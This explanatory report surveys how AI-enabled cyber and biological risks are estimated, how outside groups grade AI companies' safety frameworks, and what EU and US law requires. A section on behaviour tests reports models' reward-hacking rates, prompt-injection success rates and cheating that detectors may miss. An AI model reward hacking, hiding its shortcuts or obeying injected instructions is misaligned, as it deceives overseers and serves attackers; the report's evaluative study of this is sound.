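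Lorenz and Fritz tested AI panels on questions with known answers. They showed each panel how well various AI agents had done on a hacking benchmark and asked it to predict another agent's score. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for a prediction that just averaged the other agents' scores. The panels did much worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so their success depended on knowing something about the agents. The panels' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

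These are impressive results for point estimates, but it is much easier to infer a benchmark score from similar scores than to estimate how many people will take up crime. Good forecasts of news events would not settle whether risk estimates can be trusted either. An election forecast can eventually be checked against the result, but nobody will ever learn the exact probability that a certain kind of criminal breaks into a certain kind of company.

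AI estimators do not always err in the same direction, so analysts cannot apply one correction to them all. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransom study, Opus 4.1 expected AI to increase the quantities by more than the human experts expected, at least at high levels of ability, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had mostly expected a smaller increase than the experts. Having a model play different characters added little variety. After one round of discussion, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while estimates from the same character played by different models still differed by 4.4. Five characters played by one model therefore provide much less independent judgment than five experts.

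Analysts can, however, inspect an AI panel's reasoning and run the panel again. Both of Lorenz and Fritz's AI panels gave much lower estimates of ransom payments than the human experts did. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. Most of the AI panellists had multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was about the $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. The gap had come mostly from a misunderstanding of the question, which might have taken months to discover with a human panel.

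Jackson and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that an AI estimator is the same kind of system as the one it assesses. As models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating AI, their answers about its risks could become biased. Agreement between several models would provide little reassurance if their training data were similar. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining AI estimates with human oversight, and note that policymakers may trust human experts more even where AI forecasts are more accurate.

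### Asking for the steps or for the total

Even perfect estimates of the parts would give a wrong total if the risk model combined them wrongly. SaferAI's online critic would rather show experts a new AI model, tell them everything known about it, and ask directly how much damage it will do in a year. The experts could then account for things that a chain of multiplications leaves out, such as the chance that governments would step in if losses soared, or that software companies would use the same AI model to find their own flaws first. The critic thinks risk models contribute much more to an estimate for a nuclear plant, where engineers know how the parts fit together, than to one for crime.

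SaferAI replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to think about, and cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which estimating the parts worked better than estimating the whole. It also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a single total doesn't show. But it conceded that it hadn't tested whether its totals were more accurate than direct estimates, and would like to use both and compare them. The critic was happy for experts to use calculations to explain their forecasts.

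Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, focusing on those that destroy data. They built a simple risk model and also questioned a small group of security experts and superforecasters directly. The direct answers were inconsistent with each other. When the group estimated the chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage, their answers implied a median expected loss of $2.4 billion a year. When they estimated the damage from all data-destroying worms, the median was about $15 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti consider the higher figure implausible because it is more than ten times the historical average and the largest worms should account for most of the damage.

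This supports SaferAI's suspicion that people asked for a total may have different things in mind. However, the answers agreed much more closely on how far AI would *raise* the risk. Whichever question Halstead and Righetti asked, the median estimate rose by a factor of 3 to 4.5 if AI allowed many more people to build the attack code such worms need. Regulators may be able to rely more on relative increases like these than on the totals, although the same people could be wrong about both.

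### When the parts depend on each other

Most risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it from virus scanners. Attacks that pay well may also become more frequent, as SaferAI's critic pointed out.

A simple version of the ransom example shows the effect on the total. Assume each successful attempt costs $12 million, the success rate with AI is equally likely to be 4% or 12%, and criminals are equally likely to make 200 or 600 attempts a year. The table gives the yearly damage in each case.

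| | 200 attempts | 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% succeed | $96 million | $288 million |
| 12% succeed | $288 million | $864 million |

If the two inputs are independent, all four cases are equally likely and the average is $384 million. If criminals instead make 600 attempts when attacks pay well and fewer when they don't, only the $96 million and $864 million cases can happen. The average then rises to $480 million, and the chance of damage above $500 million doubles from 25% to 50%.

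The success rate and the number of attempts could also be linked the other way. If police shut down the most successful groups, a high success rate might go with fewer attempts, and the damage would be $288 million in both cases. Experts could agree on every number that went into the table and still not know whether the average was $288 million or $480 million.

Murray and colleagues account for some of the dependence between inputs. They ask experts for the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did. They also calculate the total many times, with values drawn from the experts' ranges. Each calculation uses a single expert's answers, so one that draws on a pessimistic expert uses pessimistic estimates throughout. But the number of attempts in their model does not depend on profits. Modelers could add such links, but someone would have to estimate how strong each one is.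 A risk model with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. SaferAI doubts that experts could estimate the links well enough to improve the result.

### Defenders who do not stand still

SaferAI's models also keep defences the same while attackers get better AI. Murray and colleagues made this simplification because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If companies respond to the first wave of attacks by improving their backups, the models will overestimate the damage.

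Comments by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) give the choice some support. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he says defenders can't let an AI agent run unchecked as attackers can, because it might break the systems it is supposed to protect. He warns that automated defence might struggle to keep up.

But defences are changing. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a British project that uses frontier AI to search government code found hundreds of possible flaws during its pilot, and the government has begun a five-year programme to build automated defences on a national scale. The NCSC also sees a widening gap between organisations that defend themselves with AI and those with weak security. A risk model with one fixed level of defence could therefore overestimate losses for banks while being about right for small manufacturers.

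Jackson and colleagues suggest either building the contest between attackers and defenders into the risk model or keeping the model simple and replacing it often. The first adds more unknown quantities. The second takes staff and money, and participants in their workshop thought the field had too little of both to keep up.

### Losses that are rare and enormous

An average can depend almost entirely on events that the experts have never seen. If 999 out of every 1,000 attacks cost $1 million and one costs $10 billion, the average is about $11 million. But an expert with records of 200 attacks would have an 82% chance of seeing only the small ones, and would then conclude that the average was $1 million.

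Real losses can be almost this uneven. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the NotPetya worm did about ten times as much damage in 2017 as WannaCry, the only other data-destroying worm since 2009 to cost $1 billion or more. Murray and colleagues accept that their method handles such extremes badly. It asks experts for an average and a range around it, and people struggle to judge how much a very unlikely catastrophe should add to the average. The researchers propose estimating extreme losses separately.

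In the worm survey, the median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026. If such a disaster cost $5 trillion, that estimate would add nearly $5 billion to the year's expected damage, while an estimate of 0.2% would add $10 billion. Few people can tell from experience whether 0.1% or 0.2% is more accurate.

Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers might prefer the probability that losses exceed a certain amount. A regulator could then consider the chance of losing more than $1 billion, for which there is some historical data, separately from the chance of losing more than $1 trillion, for which there is almost none.

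### Forecasts that events overtook

Risk estimates also depend on when AI will reach a given level of ability, and experts have predicted dates that were much too late. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters when AI would remove what they see as the main obstacle to new destructive worms, the difficulty of developing an *elite exploit*. An elite exploit is attack code that spreads without the victim doing anything, gives the attacker extensive control, and works on very widely used software. The threshold would be a study in which frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop one. In the summary, the median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but the main text puts both dates a year later.

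The experts gave their forecasts in July and August 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti did not conclude that AI had passed their test, because none of the published exploits met all their criteria and Anthropic's results came from experts with large budgets rather than from moderately skilled hackers. But they could not rule out that Mythos Preview would pass if anyone could use it without safeguards, and wrote that the forecasts "now appear conservative". In September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, which makes the 2031 forecast look even more conservative.

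The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

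The experts were more hopeful about protections. In a related scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Taken literally, the survey means that the experts' estimate should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5% as soon as they heard about o3. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group later in 2025, the median for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. The groups and definitions differ, so the results do not contradict each other. People may have taken the virology test less seriously as a sign of danger once a model had passed it and no disaster followed.

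The laboratory trial suggests that they had some reason to. Across the two surveys, experts underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how much the models would help beginners in the laboratory. In a risk model, the first error lowers the estimated risk and the second raises it, but they would cancel out only by luck.

A regulator can partly deal with outdated estimates by giving each one an expiry date. Most participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that important news, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should also trigger an update. Estimates of how much risk a given AI ability would create stay useful longer than predictions of when AI will gain that ability, because a regulator can consult them whenever the ability arrives. They still need checking, because experts may change their minds about how much risk the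 ability creates.

### Comparing the totals with events

Engineers who model floods can compare their results with flood records. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a risk model for AI catastrophes without the outcomes it is supposed to help prevent. Ordinary cybercrime is common enough to check models against, but SaferAI has not yet compared its models with records of real attacks, and Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative rather than a forecast.

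In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased it further. Amateurs who send phishing messages gained the most from the late-2025 AI. Some events in 2026 fit these estimates. In November, the NCSC reported that attacks using autonomous AI tools had risen noticeably since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools, some of them free for anyone to download, that look for systems exposed to the internet and rapidly try weak passwords. The attackers exploited no new kinds of flaw, but the NCSC said in Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* that they could now work more quickly, persistently and cheaply.

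The NCSC's description fits less well with one finding by Murray and colleagues, that the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of the increase in risk in any of their scenarios. Their AI estimators' reasoning was that more attempts would attract the police and require equipment that criminals lack. The description suggests that AI has made it easy to attack repeatedly. That is a good reason to ask experts about the number of attempts again, though it doesn't prove the estimators wrong, because the NCSC published no count per attacker.

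The yearly totals seem to contradict the story. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to about September 2025 and classed nearly half of them as nationally significant. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports 337 incidents that needed the NCSC's support in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. If the NCSC counted the same way in both years, serious attacks fell by more than half while AI models were getting much better at hacking.

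Neither the yearly figures nor the November statement is enough to establish whether the risk models are right. The figures stop just before the reported rise began, and they count incidents in one country, whereas the models estimate worldwide losses in dollars from particular kinds of attack. The models also assume that criminals have full use of the best AI without safeguards, which was not generally true in 2026. The figures also depend on how many attacks are discovered and reported. Membership of the NCSC's free warning service grew by 52% in a year, and organisations that receive more warnings may discover and report more attacks.

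Above all, nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. Jackson and colleagues note that common databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI played a part, and that sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did. They expect it to get harder to compare attacks with and without AI, because nearly all attackers will soon use AI in some way.

A proper test would start with a prediction, published before the year it covers, for a kind of attack that insurers and police already record. The prediction would state which AI models criminals are likely to have and how good the defences are, and give a best guess and a range for the losses. Investigators would then need to record successful and failed attacks, the losses, and any signs that AI was involved. They would also need attack counts made the same way over several years, including some before criminals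 had useful AI.

Analysts can test parts of a model sooner. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing individual estimates with the results of randomised trials, much as Parry and colleagues did in biology. They also recommend varying each input to see how much the total changes, since an error in an input matters less if the total hardly moves. Varying the inputs shows where better evidence would be most useful, but not whether the total is right.

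One year of published predictions could expose experts who are far too sure of themselves. Suppose SaferAI gave a range for each of its nine scenarios and was 90% confident in each. If that confidence were justified, about eight of the ranges should contain the actual losses, and if the errors were also independent, there would be less than a 1% chance that five or fewer did. But one surprise in AI progress could push several losses out of range together, so it would take more than one year to be confident in the result. Passing this test would show that a model can predict ordinary crime, but not that it can predict the trillion-dollar losses that worry regulators most.

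## How outside groups grade companies' safety practices

Outsiders can already judge how carefully a company says it manages risk and how its models behave, though it will take years to learn whether risk models predict real losses. SaferAI marks companies' safety frameworks against a checklist. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts gives companies letter grades for a wider range of practices. Gray Swan, a security start-up, tests how often AI models misbehave. The three organisations' results sometimes conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

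### How SaferAI marks a policy

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal that borrows from nuclear power, aviation and banking. Those industries have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board risk committees, so the criteria include whether an AI company has them too. They also include whether the company uses methods such as fault trees and has stated the most risk it will accept.

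The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers finding possible harms. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company accepts and which measurements it acts on. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. For each criterion, a framework gets one of seven marks from 0% to 100%. A company that says it "may" do something gets a lower mark than one that says it will.

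SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published. Stelling and colleagues used only the frameworks. They reasoned that a system card describes what a company did for one model without committing it to do the same for the next, and that counting other documents would favor companies that publish a lot. Two researchers gave the first marks and two others checked them. The paper gives reasons for all 780 marks.

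Meta got the best mark for risk modelling, which is part of risk identification. Its framework describes threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network. SaferAI gave it 50% for publishing its risk models and 50% for defining its method. It got 25% for concentrating on the most severe and probable scenarios, but nothing for feeding the results of adversarial tests back into the models. These last three marks, with their weights, make up the mark for method:

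$$0.70 \times 50 + 0.15 \times 25 + 0.15 \times 0 = 38.75$$

Meta also got 25% for having outsiders review its risk models. Publication and method each count for 40% of the risk modelling mark, and outside review for 20%:

$$0.40 \times 50 + 0.40 \times 38.75 + 0.20 \times 25 = 40.5$$

Risk modelling is 40% of risk identification. Another 40% is for covering known risks, where Meta got 17.5%, and the rest is for looking for unknown ones, where it got nothing:

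$$0.40 \times 17.5 + 0.20 \times 0 + 0.40 \times 40.5 = 23.2$$

Averaging this with Meta's marks in the other three areas (27%, 20% and 15%) gives a total of 21%. Risk modelling makes up a tenth of the total, so a perfect mark for it would have raised Meta's score to just 27%.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
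| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
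| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The marks are low partly because SaferAI deliberately holds a young industry to the standards of much older ones. But a company that matched the highest mark among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any new scientific research.

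These percentages grade companies' safety practices and don't measure the probability of harm. Anthropic scored 34% and xAI 16%, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's models are twice as safe, and nobody knows what score a company would need to be safe enough. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

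### What the weights do to the ranking

Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was. Someone else might reasonably think that how much risk a company accepts matters more than how its committees are organised. The table shows how the five highest scores change if risk analysis counts for 35% of the total instead of 25%, and governance for 15%.

| Company | SaferAI's weights | More weight on analysis |
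|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 31% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 22% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |

Moving about ten points of weight puts OpenAI in first place and brings Meta level with G42, even though no company has changed its framework. Moving about five points would be enough to bring Anthropic and OpenAI level. The larger gaps remain under either weighting, with Cohere last and Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else. A regulator could therefore use the scores to tell strong frameworks from weak ones, but shouldn't read much into a difference of one or two points.

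Whether companies should quantify catastrophic risk is disputed, and the criteria favor companies that do. A company that refuses on principle to estimate the probability of catastrophe loses marks. The effect is limited, because the five criteria that require numerical limits or thresholds make up only about 9% of the total.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven specialists, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. Each specialist decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the specialists' grades for each domain,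 then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Five of the nine answered a 35-question survey. For an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) recorded OpenAI's answers about GPT-5. OpenAI said that outside testers had continuous access for at most two to three weeks, and that the fullest access included a version without safety filters. The panel can consider such details, but the institute admits that it can't verify what individual companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

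| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July (A = 4.0) | Safety framework grade in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

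OpenAI's fall is smaller than the change in its letter grade suggests. It scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The grade appears as a C in the index's table but as a C+ in its text.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Some of this movement may come from changes to the index. The July edition added two indicators, on serious safety incidents and on military use, and the panel gained a new member. xAI got an F for current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of people, including children. It also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. The institute has published no recalculation of the December grades with the new indicators, which would help to separate changes in a company's behaviour from changes in what the panel looked at.

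Outsiders can retrace how Meta's 21% was calculated but not how the institute's panel reached a grade, because the individual experts' grades are confidential and their weights are not fixed. However, the panel can consider evidence that a checklist misses. For example, it gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy but marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company.

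SaferAI and the panel disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because Meta made more explicit promises about risk modelling and monitoring in its framework. The panel put Google DeepMind well ahead overall and also graded its framework higher. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but their assessments are not fully independent. For safety frameworks, the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, and its panel did only the grading.

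### Grading what models do

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which ranks models by their behaviour on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at a rate of 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

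Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances to cheat each day would cheat at least once on 55% of days. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate "very close to 0%". It also argues that a model that cheats when little is at stake may do worse when more is. That is plausible, but a cheating rate doesn't measure whether a model behaves worse as the stakes rise.

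The ranking depends on the kind of misbehaviour. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the benchmark for this attack, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. An open model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%. Google had one of the worst results for cheating and the best for resisting attackers, though with different models. A customer choosing between Google's models would not see either result in a single grade for the company.

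Different tests of cheating give different rankings too. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on it, at 11%, which was still nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating, so differences in instructions may explain some of the gap between tests.

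Results can also change quickly from one model to the next. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. A few months later, a newer OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem, or the two tests may prompt cheating in different ways.

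Evaluators also have to recognise the cheating. The US standards agency NIST cautions that its figures show what its transcript-review software detected, not how any model behaves in absolute terms, so the software could miss cheating by a model that hid its shortcuts well.

Behaviour tests can still show how a model acts, which a policy cannot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues for testing the strength of safeguards instead of relying on developers' claims. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks SaferAI rated highest, also had the models that cheated least on Gray Swan's test. Good policies might lead to honest models, but these two companies might instead employ more people to work on both. Behaviour tests also provide little evidence of what a company would do if it found a dangerous ability in its next model, which a framework is meant to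 set out.

### Good policies on paper

xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its tests, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds for hacking. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 exceeded them, and that the final version of the framework, published a month after the model, left them out. A rater who read only the final version would see no sign that the model had crossed a line.

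A grade can also be too low if a company has careful procedures that it doesn't publish, perhaps because detailed promises could expose it to lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues accept that such a company could score below one with weaker practices and better paperwork. They argue that it should publish the procedures anyway, because a framework is meant to let others hold the company to it.

The grades also depend much more on whether a company has made a commitment than on how good the commitment is. A company can get credit for defining a capability threshold even if a dangerous model would fall below it, and for promising an outside audit even if it chooses an auditor who knows little about AI.

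This lets companies write their frameworks to fit the criteria. If Google DeepMind copied the best governance commitments from the other eleven frameworks, its governance mark would rise from 12% to 75% and its total from 20% to 36%, ahead of Anthropic, without any improvement to its tests or safeguards. The new committees might do a lot of good, but SaferAI would have to give the marks before anyone knew whether they ever overruled a manager. An outside auditor with access to minutes and staff could check whether they had.

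Behaviour tests have a similar weakness. A developer could train a model on tasks like those in a public benchmark until it stopped cheating on them, even though it still cheated elsewhere. Keeping the test scenarios secret would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check the rater's work.

Companies object to being marked down for vague wording. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors did less. Stelling and colleagues also cite an argument, made in defence of Anthropic's 2026 policy, that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. They accept that flexibility makes sense if a framework is mainly a way for a company to learn, but reply that phrases like "as appropriate" leave little to check if the public is supposed to use the framework to hold the company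 to account.

### Who grades the graders

SaferAI helped G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that SaferAI later ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, and G42 named SaferAI and METR as contributors in an announcement published by Zawya. SaferAI may have graded its own advice leniently. G42 also had help from people who knew what SaferAI thinks a good framework contains, and the other eleven companies may not have had such help.

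The published marks can be used to check how much the first worry matters. G42 got 90% on five criteria, including those for a risk committee and for yearly external audits. If a stricter marker had given it 50% on all five, its total would have fallen by about 2.5 points, and it would still have been narrowly ahead of Meta. Leaving G42 out would lower the best achievable score from 54% to about 52%. So the paper's main findings don't depend on G42, but G42's third place is less secure. An outside marker could settle the matter by grading G42's framework again.

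The Future of Life Institute has political interests. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, according to its website. After the December 2025 grades came out, its president, Max Tegmark, complained in The American Bazaar that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. The index's indicators include whether a company supports safety regulation, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it has endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. The institute lists that statement among its own projects.

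A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if its models were safe. The institute's answer to this concern is to have an independent panel decide the grades. But the institute chooses the indicators, and it also chose the panel's members, for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The three indicators above probably have little effect, because they are among ten in the information sharing category, which accounts for a sixth of the overall grade.

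Gray Swan has a commercial interest. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it advertises safety tests to the kind of company it ranks. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are in the tracker. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's poor results suggest that the partnership didn't get it a good ranking, but the partnership could still have subtler effects, such as influencing which tests Gray Swan publishes. Readers could judge this better if they had a list of Gray Swan's customers and what they pay.

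### Whether grades change anything

Stelling and colleagues say research suggests that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Their evidence is thin. None of the four works they cite is about AI companies. Two are about how a company's social record affects recruitment, and one is about shaming corporate offenders. The fourth is about contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren and was presumably cited by mistake.

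Several companies weakened their commitments while outside groups were grading them. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, and both lost marks. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the three internal councils it had named as overseeing its decisions with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Its new threshold for AI research has no figure, whereas the old one gave a doubling in the pace of progress as an example. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Low grades evidently did not stop companies from weakening their commitments, though they might have weakened them further without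 the grades.

Meta is the most hopeful case, because its grade rose after it published a fuller framework and ran more tests. But the institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Those deadlines would explain the timing at least as well as a desire for better grades does.

Better evidence that ratings influence companies would be a change that no law required, made soon after a rater asked for it. SaferAI gave all twelve companies 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Anthropic's 2026 policy lets outside reviewers publish their findings when they carry out a full review, which is a step towards such a promise. The change came after SaferAI's criticism, but the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism caused it.

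## What the law requires of companies' risk assessments

Companies can ignore low grades from outside groups, but the law now requires some of the practices those groups look for. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to the largest AI developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Six American companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Neither the laws nor the accord sets a maximum allowed probability of a disaster.

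| | Risk model | Numerical estimate | Threshold | Published policy | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Required | Optional | Required, but the company sets it | Summary, where necessary | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Not required | The company describes its own | Required | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | The company describes its own | Required | A new state office and the Attorney General |
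| White House Accord | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | An auditor the company hires, and its board |

### The EU's code, step by step

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm that stems from those models' abilities and can spread widely. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details in its Safety and Security chapter. A company that follows the code must complete a series of steps before it releases a model.

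The company starts by listing the risks, four of which are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It then writes scenarios in which each risk leads to harm. The company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be, so it has a lot of freedom over which attacks to consider.

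Next, the company gathers evidence from sources such as past incidents, expert interviews and tests of the AI model, and builds a risk model. It must "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The code defines risk modelling as a structured way of specifying the pathways by which a risk could become real, so a diagram without numbers may be enough. But "state of the art" means the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. If numerical models like SaferAI's become the forefront, a company that uses only words may struggle to defend its method, even if the code stays the same. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief, explains that the risk model should also influence which tests the company runs.

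The company must then "estimate the probability and severity of harm", and the estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The code's examples include a single word such as "moderate" and a grid that combines a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore both comply if one called a disaster unlikely but severe and the other gave it a 1% to 3% chance of causing €500 million to €2 billion in damage. The second company's figures imply an expected loss of between €5 million and €60 million, which the AI Office could compare with other estimates.

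To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares it with *risk tiers* that it has set in advance. These must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they can also take account of risk estimates. For the four compulsory risks, the company can add risk thresholds to these capability thresholds but can't replace them. If it judged hacking only by whether the uplift stayed below $200 million a year, as in the ransom example, it would not be following the code.

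At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Astra has reached Critical, the top tier on OpenAI's scale for hacking, so OpenAI would need to define a higher one. Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic would have to set one in another document.

The company also has to allow a safety margin that accounts for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, safeguards that people get around, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

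For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office will be able to check these forecasts within a few years, which it can't do with estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. A company whose models keep reaching new tiers earlier than it predicted would have a good reason to widen its safety margin.

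Finally, the company may go ahead only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable, using risk tiers that it wrote itself. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

### Who checks the company's reasoning

The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must include the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

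The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. A company can deliver it on the day the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the office has an interim version and believes the company is acting in good faith. So the office may not finish checking the reasoning until people are already using the model. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

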